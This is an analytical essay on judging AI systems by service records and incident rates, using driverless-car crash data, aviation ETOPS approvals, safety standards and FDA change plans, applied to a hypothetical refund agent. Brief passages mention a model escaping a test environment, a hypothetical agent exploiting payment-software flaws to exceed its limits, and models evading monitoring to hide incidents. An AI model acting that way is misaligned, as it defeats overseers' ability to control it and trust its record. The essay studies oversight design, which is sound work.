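A safeguard sometimes changes what happens next, which makes it harder to tell whether the original decision was wrong. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that makes a driverless car brake. A safe stop does not prove that the car needed to brake. An investigator has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends partly on the model used. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging each decision with the software version, the information the monitor had and the driving conditions. Investigators should then judge the decision by a rule written in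 advance that does not rely on the monitor's own score. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to keep the customer's message, the receipt, the order and the refund policy that applied that day.

### Crash rates for driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best-developed incident rates of any AI system, partly because US law requires companies to report crashes. Under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a qualifying crash if the driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or the car hits a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian is unhurt. Many less serious crashes, including those with more than $1,000 in damage, go into monthly reports.

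In 2026, NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimated that companies would report about 5,425 driverless-system crashes a year. But the agency does not require them to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so it has a good count of crashes but cannot calculate a rate from it. Fourteen groups and individuals commented on the reporting order that year. Some asked for changes, but NHTSA kept it as it was.

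The number of reported incidents also depends on monitoring. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data may report more crashes than one that waits to hear from customers. This is mainly a problem for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, because robotaxi companies watch their fleets closely.

The reporting rules also change. Until 2025, driverless-car companies had to report even minor contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Consumer Reports criticised the agency for no longer requiring a report for driver-assistance systems when the only qualifying result is a towed vehicle. Both changes would reduce the number of reports even if the cars drove as before.

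Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. Through June 2026, Waymo cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 841 more such crashes over the same distance. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault.

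Waymo builds the human benchmark from police records and mileage data for the areas where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses, which leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. This adjustment raises the human rate and so makes Waymo's reduction larger. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%.

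The choice of area has a larger effect. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below the Phoenix one.

Comparisons of crash rates also depend on whether the rates count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts crashed vehicles, because its mileage covers only its own cars. Comparing it with the human rate per crash would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

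The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, made its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. It first had to remove duplicates and judge which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of these crashes 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure, which is good evidence that Waymo's result does not depend on the company's own choices.

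Both comparisons have limits. The human average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a careful person. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a separate rate for such drivers. Its benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The result therefore cannot show how they would perform on unfamiliar rural roads.

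Deaths are still too rare for a precise comparison, since the average US rate would result in only about three in 271 million miles. IIHS thinks the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, because IIHS researchers had to do so much work to make the records comparable and could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

To learn whether an AI agent does better than the people it replaces, the regulator would need a human benchmark for that agent. For the refund agent, the retailer could have reviewers check a random sample of its employees' decisions, with the same seeded errors mixed in. Otherwise the agent could look worse just because its work was checked more closely than the employees' work ever was.

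### What AI developers publish

Developers of general-purpose models publish far less about incidents in real use. One of the most detailed figures comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Based on the 850 million weekly users ChatGPT had that December, this would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

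The figure describes users rather than failures by the model, so it measures exposure to a possible incident. The unit again affects how large the figure seems. If every user had 20 conversations a week, and each affected user showed these signs in only one of them, the share of conversations would be 0.0075%. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, Google had not published a similar figure for its chatbot, Gemini.

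Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figure to estimate a rate of harmful replies. They assumed that 0.15% applied to US users of all the main chatbots, which gave about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI had also published test results showing how often its models gave undesirable replies in difficult conversations of this kind. From these results, the researchers estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

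On these estimates, the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%, while the number that went wrong rose by about two-thirds. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Each conversation had probably become safer, though someone who looked only at the database would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. But more people were having harmful conversations, so a regulator would need to consider the total as well as the rate.

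The estimates are rough because OpenAI's tests used difficult conversations, which may go wrong more often than ordinary ones, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently. After allowing for uncertainty in their figures, the researchers gave a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had risen. The data were inconclusive in the remaining cases.

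OpenAI's forecasts of forbidden replies by GPT-5.6 are closer to what a deployment gate requires, but they don't cover agents' actions. OpenAI has disclosed that it notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cautions that incident figures from OpenAI and Anthropic depend on how much each company invests in detection, so OpenAI would probably have notified fewer organisations if it had searched less thoroughly. To turn the 100 notifications into a rate, OpenAI would have to publish how many agent sessions it searched, how many incidents it found in them, and what share of deliberately planted incidents the same search could find.

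## Carrying a record over to a changed system

*Carry-over* means crediting a new version with its predecessor's service record. A regulator can justify this when separate evidence shows that the change probably did not make the system less safe. The amount of credit depends on how strong that evidence is. If the evidence is weak, even a very long clean record for the old version adds little confidence in the new one.

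### Aviation's three routes

A manufacturer can get ETOPS approval for a twin-engine aircraft in three ways, which differ in how much real service must come first.

| Route | Service before approval | Other main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Service experience | Normally 250,000 engine-hours | A shutdown rate within the limit, and repairs for known causes |
| Early ETOPS | None | Analysis of past faults, engine and aircraft tests, and close tracking of problems |
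| Combined | At least 15,000 engine-hours | The same as Early ETOPS, but with a simpler flight test |

The FAA requires a manufacturer that chooses Early ETOPS to show what it changed to prevent a repeat of each relevant problem on its earlier aircraft that caused, or could have caused, an engine shutdown or a diversion. The manufacturer must also consider suppliers' parts and, where it can get the information, similar equipment on other companies' aircraft. The earlier aircraft's record therefore identifies faults to prevent, but its shutdown rate does not carry over to the new aircraft.

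The manufacturer then runs an engine through a long test, takes it apart completely and inspects the parts. It also flies at least one aircraft on simulated ETOPS routes, including diversions of the maximum length the approval would allow.

Early ETOPS in effect moves the 250,000 engine-hours to after approval. During those hours, the manufacturer must promptly report problems to the FAA, including shutdowns, fuel losses, turnbacks and precautionary thrust reductions, and propose solutions. For a twin-engine airplane, this duty continues until the shutdown rate is within the limit and the FAA considers it stable.

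The rules also give credit for the parts of an aircraft that stay the same. If a manufacturer modifies an approved combination without needing a new aircraft type certificate, the FAA can let it track problems in the changed systems only. If the change includes a new type of engine, the manufacturer must also track every problem with the new engine installation.

### The Boeing 777

Boeing wanted Early ETOPS because, as DeSantis explains, its competitors' three-engine MD-11 and four-engine Airbus A340 could cross the Pacific as soon as an airline received them. Under the usual rules, an airline would have had to fly the twin-engine 777 for two years before using it on 180-minute routes.

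Critics doubted that tests could replace those years, including Richard Livingston, a former FAA official who led a passengers' association. He said that "no amount of testing can take the place of real life." The FAA had some evidence that a new aircraft could be reliable from the start. One engine type on the Airbus A320 had only two shutdowns in its first two years of service. After four months, its rate was 0.14 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, seven times the limit for 180-minute routes, but this was mainly because the fleet had flown so little.

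For each type of engine on the 777, Boeing and the engine maker ran one engine through 3,000 simulated flights and tested an aircraft for 1,000 flight cycles. Norris, reporting for FlightGlobal, says United Airlines flew 90 of those cycles to simulate airline service. By 1995, the 777 had also made eight 180-minute diversions on one engine. These 24 hours equalled the total diversion time of 767s in their first five years of ETOPS flights. FAA staff spent 120,000 hours on the 777, about three times as many as on any other aircraft.

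The FAA approved the Pratt & Whitney version for 180 minutes in May 1995, just before it entered service. United kept to 120 minutes for the first few months to reassure its pilots' union.

European regulators were more cautious, allowing 120 minutes at first. They allowed 180 only after 20,000 hours for the Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce engines, or 50,000 for General Electric's GE90. The GE90 needed more because it was not derived from an existing engine, so the other two were in effect credited with 30,000 hours for the records of the engines they came from. Air & Space's *Old Faithful* describes the 120-minute limit as lasting one year.

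The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003) reviews how the 777 performed. None of its three engine types had an in-flight shutdown for at least the first year. Shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018 per 1,000 hours for Pratt & Whitney, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce and 0.021 for General Electric, whose rate was briefly just over the limit of 0.02. Europe's extra year would have ended before the first Pratt & Whitney shutdown, in August 1996, 14 months after that version entered service.

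Inspectors who took the test engines apart had found conditions that later caused shutdowns or diversions in service, but they classed these conditions as minor deviations and nobody had to investigate further. The tests were also a poor match for long routes, because only 91 of the 1,000 flight cycles lasted two hours or more. The FAA therefore proposed longer test flights and a compulsory, more thorough inspection of the engines.

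### A new 737 with a reliable predecessor

Boeing's next attempt to shorten the wait was less successful. The 737 Next Generation (737NG) was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA considered exceptionally reliable and had already approved for 120-minute ETOPS. Boeing put it through much of the 777 programme, but not the 1,000-cycle aircraft test. The FAA agreed to let Boeing request approval after 15,000 engine-hours instead of 250,000, partly because of the older 737's record.

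The fleet reached 15,000 hours in April 1998 without a shutdown. The first shutdown came on May 9, before the FAA had finished its assessment, and five more followed by the end of July. In June, the shutdown rate reached 0.085 per 1,000 hours, above the limit of 0.05 for 120-minute routes. The six shutdowns had three different causes, and new aircraft were entering service so quickly that problems appeared faster than the manufacturers could fix them. The FAA approved the 737NG about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours and a shutdown rate of 0.020.

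The 15,000 hours without a shutdown were weak evidence that the fleet met the limit, because they put the 95% upper bound at 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, four times the limit. A fleet with a true rate of 0.085 per 1,000 hours, which is also above the limit, would have had a 28% chance of running that long without a shutdown.

The FAA nevertheless kept a combined route with a minimum of 15,000 hours. It argued that if it had approved the 737NG in April, it would have learned of the problems from Boeing's reports in time to order repairs or withdraw the approval. This is plausible, but it makes carry-over depend on how quickly the regulator can respond. The FAA itself concluded that a large, fast-growing fleet might take far more resources to manage than the small 777 fleet had.

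### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant when pressure gets too high. It lets engineers rely on an existing component's past service if they can show that the component is *proven in use*. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) says this requires a record from an identical system used under identical conditions, and objects that the rule throws away useful evidence. A small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does, so the paper argues that the old record should still count for something.

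The standard's wording is less strict than this description suggests. According to Omron, which makes industrial controls, the part on hardware allows earlier conditions that are "sufficiently close to" the new ones. If the conditions differ in any way, engineers must also use analysis and testing.

Others think the standard is too loose. In a critique published by RVS, a German research group, Ladkin imagines a program that has run for half a million hours without an error before its owner connects it to new peripheral devices. Ladkin points out that the standard's software part requires only "sufficiently similar" use, so the owner would not have to show that the new devices behave exactly like the old ones. A new edition of the standard should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

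Even the looser reading requires good records. The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) lists the minimum evidence, including hours in use, a clearly comparable application, and a formal data collection system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. The user also needs evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality and configuration, meaning which versions of which parts a product contains. If the developer of the refund agent changed the model without telling the retailer, the retailer could not meet these minimum conditions.

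### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some future updates approved in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can skip that review if the change follows a *predetermined change control plan* that the FDA has already authorised.

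The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on devices that use AI describes three parts of a plan:

- **Planned modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether they will apply to every device or differ between hospitals.
- **A protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, including the standard each change must meet.
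- **An impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the manufacturer will control the risks, and how the changes could affect one another.

A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer has described in advance, in enough detail to test. The device must keep its intended use. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

One device with such a plan is Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and other users take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress wrote these plans into law. The FDA's rules for this type of software require a protocol that identifies how large a change can be before it significantly affects safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also include the measures and pass marks the manufacturer will use to assess smaller changes. Retraining the software on more scans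 might fit such a plan, but using it to diagnose heart disease would be a new purpose and need a new review.

Under these plans, permission carries over to the new version if it passes tests that the FDA accepted before anyone knew the results. The old version's service record doesn't count as evidence for the new one. The retailer could use a similar plan when it rewords the refund agent's instructions. It might require the agent to handle 6,000 stored requests without an incident, which would show with 95% confidence that its incident rate on requests like these was below 5 per 10,000.

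A plan of this kind works best for software that changes in separate updates. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while in use. With learning AI, there may be no single version that a test result or service record describes.

### Confidence that the new version is no worse

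Salako and colleagues offer a way to give a new system (version B) partial credit for the record of the old one (version A). Their method extends conservative Bayesian inference, so it again relies on the least favourable belief. The assessor has to supply φ, the probability that B fails no more often than A.

The evidence for φ depends on what changed. If the developer removed known faults, B will probably fail less often, but repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The first shutdown of a Pratt & Whitney engine on the 777 happened because someone had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line during a fleet upgrade. Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often similar repairs have made similar systems worse.

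If the developer built B from scratch with better methods, the evidence is about those methods in general. B could still be an unusually poor product of good methods, or A an unusually good product of worse ones. An excellent record for A can therefore be a reason to doubt that B is as good.

The evidence is stronger if B is A with an independent safety monitor added. As long as the monitor can only prevent unsafe actions, B will fail unsafely only in cases where A would have failed too, whatever A's failure rate is. A badly built monitor could still cause problems.

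The assessor should choose φ separately for each type of incident. Suppose the retailer adds ordinary software that blocks any refund for a receipt someone has already used. This should not cause the agent to pay any more false claims, so φ could be very high for that type of incident. But the software might also block valid claims, for example when a customer returns two items from the same receipt, so the retailer could not use the same φ for wrongful refusals.

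The same reasoning applies when only the system's surroundings change. If a system has worked well in a test that deliberately included more difficult cases than normal use, it will probably do at least as well in normal use. The assessor still has to allow for mistakes about which cases are difficult.

### What version A's clean record adds

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to a driverless car. They want 95% confidence that version B causes no more deaths per mile than the average human driver. Before any road tests, the assessor has a prior confidence θ (theta) of 90% that version A has met its design goal, a death rate one hundredth of the human rate.

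The least favourable belief consistent with θ and φ divides the probability among three possibilities. In the table, "just too dangerous" means a death rate at or very slightly above the human level.

| Possibility | Starting probability | If θ = 90% and φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the design goal | φ + θ − 1 | 70% |
| Both versions are just too dangerous | 1 − θ | 10% |
| A is almost perfect, but B is just too dangerous | 1 − φ | 20% |

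Suppose A has driven *a* miles and B has driven *b* miles, all without a death. If ε is the death rate in the design goal and p is the human rate, the three possibilities have these weights:

Both good: G = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(a + b)

Both bad: S = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(a + b)

Only B bad: D = (1 − φ) × (1 − p)^b

The guaranteed confidence in B is G / (G + S + D). The method gives no guarantee if φ is at most 1 − θ.

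A's miles reduce S, because a dangerous version A would probably have had a fatal crash eventually. They don't reduce D, because an almost perfect version A would have a clean record no matter how dangerous B was, so only B's own miles can reduce that doubt.

Zhao and colleagues calculated that A must drive 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence by itself. The last column below gives their results for B once A has driven that far. The other figures come from the formula.

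| φ, confidence that B is no worse | Confidence in B before either version drives | After A's 69 million clean miles | Clean miles B still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 95% | None |
| 99% | 89% | 94% | About 19 million |
| 80% | 70% | 74% | About 170 million |

If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, A's miles count in full. A doubt of only 1% adds 19 million miles to the number required. With a doubt of 20%, A's record raises confidence in B by just four percentage points.

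### Why B can need more miles than A

In the last row, B needs about 170 million clean miles to reach a level of confidence that A reached with 69 million, even though the assessor thinks B is probably at least as safe as A. This looks paradoxical, and it might seem better to ignore A's record and assess B as a new car.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor starts with less assurance about B than about A. The assessor had 90% confidence that A met the design goal. There is only an 80% chance that B is no worse than A, which guarantees only 70% confidence that B meets the goal. B would need about 194 million miles if A had never driven, so A's record reduces the requirement by only around 20 million.

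The assessor could start again with 90% confidence in B only if separate evidence supported that figure, such as a thorough analysis of B's own design. Salako and colleagues found that such evidence can noticeably increase confidence. They also warn assessors not to choose whichever set of assumptions gives the best result, which a developer would be tempted to do if it could save 100 million miles of driving.

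However far A drives, its record alone cannot raise confidence in B above (φ + θ − 1)/θ. With the figures in the last row, that limit is 78%. To reach 95% confidence in B without any driving by B, the assessor would need a φ above 95.5%. With φ at 99%, about 93 million clean miles by A would be enough.

Beyond some point, more clean miles for A reduce the guaranteed confidence in B. They make it more likely that A is almost perfect, and under the least favourable belief, an almost perfect A comes with a dangerous B. Nothing the assessor has supplied rules out this belief, though Salako and colleagues expect readers to find it unreasonable because experience would rarely support it. An assessor who has evidence against it can fix this by adding that evidence to the calculation.

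All these results assume that A has had no failures. If A fails and the developer repairs it, the failure may also cast doubt on the reasons for trusting the design. Littlewood and Wright studied how much failure-free testing a repaired program should complete. Salako and colleagues leave the case of a new version whose predecessor has failed to future work.

### The same car in a different season

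*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a driverless car that stays the same while its driving conditions change. In its example, the car has a clean record from autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to know how safe it will be in the same city in spring and summer. Difficult situations, such as heavy traffic in the rain, make up 14% of what the car meets in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones.

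The assessor is 90% confident that the car will fail no more often in the warmer months. For each season, the assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000. The aim is to show that it fails in at most one situation in 1,000 during the warmer months.

With these figures, 1,000 clean situations in winter can replace about 120 in summer. If the car has handled 200 summer situations, the winter record raises confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and more winter driving would add very little.

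The exchange rate depends heavily on the 90%, which the weather data do not determine. Fewer difficult situations are a good reason to expect fewer failures, but summer could bring a hazard the car rarely met in winter, such as low sun or crowds of cyclists. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to extend the method to cases where the software also changes.

### When carry-over is justified

Before a record is carried over from A to B, someone must know which version produced it, how much use it covers and how many incidents the monitoring missed. If A's incidents went unnoticed, B would be trusted because of a record that makes A look more reliable than it was.

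The developer also has to describe the change and show what stayed the same. The FAA can limit its attention to a changed fuel pump because engineers know what the pump connects to. A software developer would need similar evidence that the change did not affect behaviour elsewhere. That evidence is much harder to provide for a retrained model than for a new payment limit.

The claim that the new version is no worse needs evidence other than A's good record, such as the developer's history of updates. In the driverless-car example, the developer would have to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.5% of its updates make the system less safe, which would take about 65 comparable updates, none of them harmful. Few developers will have that many, so most new versions should complete some supervised use of their own. The evidence must cover every type of incident counted at the gate, and the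 new version should do the same work under conditions that are no harder.

Even then, the new version should start on a scale small enough that the developer can fix problems faster than they multiply. Boeing could do this with the 777, but not at first with the 737NG. The regulator also needs prompt reports and the power to restrict the system again.

Finally, a developer should not carry one old record through a long series of updates. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that each new version is no worse than the one before. After five updates, the assessor is guaranteed only 95% confidence that the latest version is no worse than the original. In the driverless-car example, that is already too low for the original's record to be enough by itself. Similarly, under US law, a manufacturer that wants to show a new medical device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version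 the FDA reviewed, not with one that has since changed under a plan.

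## Capability jumps between model versions

A *capability jump* is a version change after which an AI system can do things its predecessor could not. The new version may make fewer mistakes in its existing job and still be more dangerous. An assessor can check whether it pays false refund claims more often than the old version did, because both versions could pay them, but there is no old incident rate to compare for something only the new version can do.

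### Hazards the old version could not create

Engines rarely pose this problem. A new engine may shut down more or less often than the last one, but it does the same job, so the FAA can count shutdowns for both.

Suppose the refund agent's payment software has a flaw that would let a skilled programmer pay out more than the 20-dollar limit. The old model never exceeds the limit in 30,000 requests, so the 95% upper bound on its rate of overpayments is 1 per 10,000 requests. But an overpayment appears in the record only if the agent attempts one and succeeds. If the old model would have succeeded in only 1% of its attempts, it could have been making them in up to 1 in 100 requests. A new model that tried equally often and succeeded half the time could exceed the limit in 50 of every 10,000 requests.

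Counting attempts, including blocked ones, makes the old record more useful. If the old model made no attempts in 30,000 requests, the bound of 1 per 10,000 applies to all attempts, whether or not they would have succeeded. But the stronger model may still attempt things the weaker one never did. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, a much weaker model would probably have stayed inside the test environment, but only because it lacked the skill to get out.

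### How behaviour changes between versions

A new version can improve in one respect and get worse in another, as OpenAI expected of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies about mental health and its forbidden sexual content. A regulator that combined both kinds of failure into one rate could miss a serious deterioration in one of them.

Behaviour can also get worse without any gain in capability, as it did when researchers trained language models to sound warmer. A retailer might consider it a cosmetic change to make its refund agent friendlier. If the agent also became more willing to accept false claims, a test of general ability would probably not reveal the problem.

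An agent's record can still look good after an unannounced update has made the agent worse. Suppose the developer replaces the refund agent's model halfway through its 40,000 requests without telling the retailer. The old model causes no incidents in the first 20,000 requests, and the new one causes 12 in the rest. The combined rate of 3 per 10,000 is within the retailer's limit of 5, but the new model's rate is 6 per 10,000, which is over the limit.

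The retailer could look for unannounced changes by running the same stored requests every week and comparing the answers. It would be simpler to require the developer to announce every update and put a version number on each decision in the log.

### How much changes during one stage

An airline normally flies an aircraft for 12 months at one ETOPS stage before it moves to the next. The best AI models improve a great deal in that time. METR tracks their progress with the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in 12 months.

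Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. If the trend continued for another year, the best models would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour working weeks. That would not necessarily make them ten times as dangerous. A refund takes minutes, so the refund agent may hardly need the extra ability, but it would matter more if the agent began using its tools for something else.

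Developers also release new versions faster than a 12-month stage allows. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-6.2 less than a year later, with at least GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in between, an average of less than three months between releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about five months after Fable 5. A customer that always used OpenAI's latest model would never have had a year's record for any of these versions.

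But AI systems can do far more work in a short time than aircraft can. A regulator that measures exposure in tasks can therefore learn quickly about some faults, though not all. The table assumes a model that completes 10 million tasks a day.

| Fault | What the record would contain |
|---|---|
| Harms 1 task in 10,000, visible at once | About 1,000 incidents on the first day |
| Harms 1 task in 100 million, visible at once | About one incident every 10 days |
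| Harms 1 task in a billion, visible at once | About one incident every 100 days |
| Harms 1 task in 10,000, visible after six months | Nothing for six months, then about 1,000 incidents a day |

In the last case, the model would have completed about 180,000 harmful tasks before anyone discovered the first one. Harm could be delayed like this if an agent wrote software with a hidden fault, or if a wrong prescription slowly made a patient worse. Adding users would increase the eventual damage without revealing it any sooner.

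A regulator could require a minimum number of tasks and a minimum observation period, with the period based on how long the relevant harm takes to appear. For incorrect refunds, a few weeks might be enough. For a treatment whose side effects take six months to develop, the regulator would have to wait at least that long or find an early warning sign to count instead.

### Five rules for a changed model

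Suppose the refund agent has reached the 500-dollar stage and handles 7,500 requests a month, so building a new record of 30,000 requests takes four months. The developer then offers one of two updates. The small one corrects a fault that makes the agent misread dates on receipts. The large one replaces the model with one that handles refunds better but can also find and exploit flaws in software.

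| Rule | Small update | Large jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Four months back at 20 dollars in return for a repair | A new record before the model handles larger refunds |
| Partial credit, for example half the usual exposure | Two months back at 20 dollars | Credit for a record that does not cover the new hazard |
| Reset only above a measured capability increase | The agent stays at 500 dollars, even if the repair broke something else | A new record, provided the measure detects the jump |
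| A separate record for each permission | Only the record for refund decisions needs review | New tools start without a record, but the agent may misuse the old ones in new ways |
| A frozen version | The fault remains | The old model stays, with neither the new hazard nor the improvement |

Under a full reset, an agent whose model changed every three months would never complete the four months it needed. The retailer would also have a reason to refuse repairs.

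The retailer could avoid some of the cost by running both versions. The old one would keep handling refunds of up to $500, while the new one would start with refunds of up to $20, with an employee checking every decision. Customers would hardly notice, but the developer would have to keep the old version available. The new version would also build its record more slowly because it would receive only some of the requests.

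A single fraction for partial credit is easy to administer, but no fraction suits both updates. The developer may have strong evidence that the date repair is harmless, which would justify more than half credit. After the large jump, the new model should get no credit for hazards the old model could not create, even if it should get plenty for reading receipts correctly.

A limit on how much capability can increase between versions avoids restarting the service record for every minor change. The regulator should measure the increase from the last version that earned its own record. Otherwise, the developer could divide one large jump into several small ones. If the limit were five points on some capability scale, three updates of two points each would pass if each was compared with the version before it. But the third version would be six points above the original, so it would need a new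 record if the regulator compared it with the original.

Keeping a separate record for each permission works best when ordinary software enforces the permissions. An agent's record in paying refunds should not help it get permission to edit customer accounts. But an agent that finds a flaw in the payment system could cause trouble with any of its permissions. The regulator would therefore still need a shared record of attempts to get around controls, and a bad result in that record should affect every permission.

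Freezing a system's model version makes the most sense where errors are serious and newer models offer little benefit. A system that renews prescriptions for blood thinners, for instance, could keep the same model long enough for physicians to learn about delayed harm. But a frozen system's past incident rate could understate its current risk if its surroundings change. Customers might use newer AI models to forge better receipts, for example, and fool a frozen refund agent more often.

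The rules probably work best together. The retailer could freeze the model between scheduled updates. After a small repair, it could test the model on stored requests and then fully check its work for a few weeks. A model above the capability limit would have to earn a new record with a 20-dollar limit while the old version handled larger refunds. The retailer would keep a separate record for each new tool. This would take more work than a single rule, but it would spare the retailer four months of restrictions after a date repair without letting a much stronger model inherit the 500-dollar limit.

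### How to measure a jump

A capability limit needs a measure that the developer cannot easily manipulate. The simplest candidate is training computation, which California's SB 53 uses to identify frontier models. But Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Recent progress has come mainly from better algorithms, so a reset rule based on computation would have missed those models.

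Pachocki's proposed limits on stronger models rely partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers can measure it after the first phase of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant, so a regulator could learn about a jump early.

However, loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's paper, gives the figures below. AECI is Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

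| OpenAI model | Approximate pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss but scored 12 points below o3. A reset rule based on loss might have made GPT-4.5 start a new service record while letting o3 keep GPT-4o's.

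A fixed loss limit would also trigger resets at very different intervals as progress speeds up or slows down. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Suppose a regulator required a new record whenever loss fell by 0.028, the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. This would happen about every 15 months at the earlier pace and about every two months at the later pace, which is too soon for many customers to finish a stage.

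The acceleration may partly reflect how OpenAI took the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a concern that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits using little test text. In the same data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, despite almost three years of progress between them.

Developers could also manipulate the figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick but would probably miss some subtler ones. The auditor might also struggle to decide whether a change in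 training was cheating, since developers have legitimate reasons to change how a model divides text into pieces or what it learns to predict.

A capability index does measure gains from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with similar losses scored 130, 133 and 140. If the regulator set the limit at five points, the second version could keep the first version's service record, but the third would need its own.

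Such a small limit may be within the measurement error, though. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a similar index, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a plausible range from about 151.5 to 158.4. A developer whose new model scored six points higher could reasonably argue that the true difference was less than five points. The regulator could require a new record whenever the increase might exceed the limit, which would also give developers a reason to pay for better measurements.

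A single score can also hide a large gain in one dangerous skill. If a model became much better at hacking and slightly better at everything else, its overall score might rise only modestly. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to track several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The ability to evade monitoring is especially important for a service record, because a new model that can hide its incidents may appear to have a clean record. Before giving the model any credit, the regulator should have an auditor retest the monitors with seeded errors.

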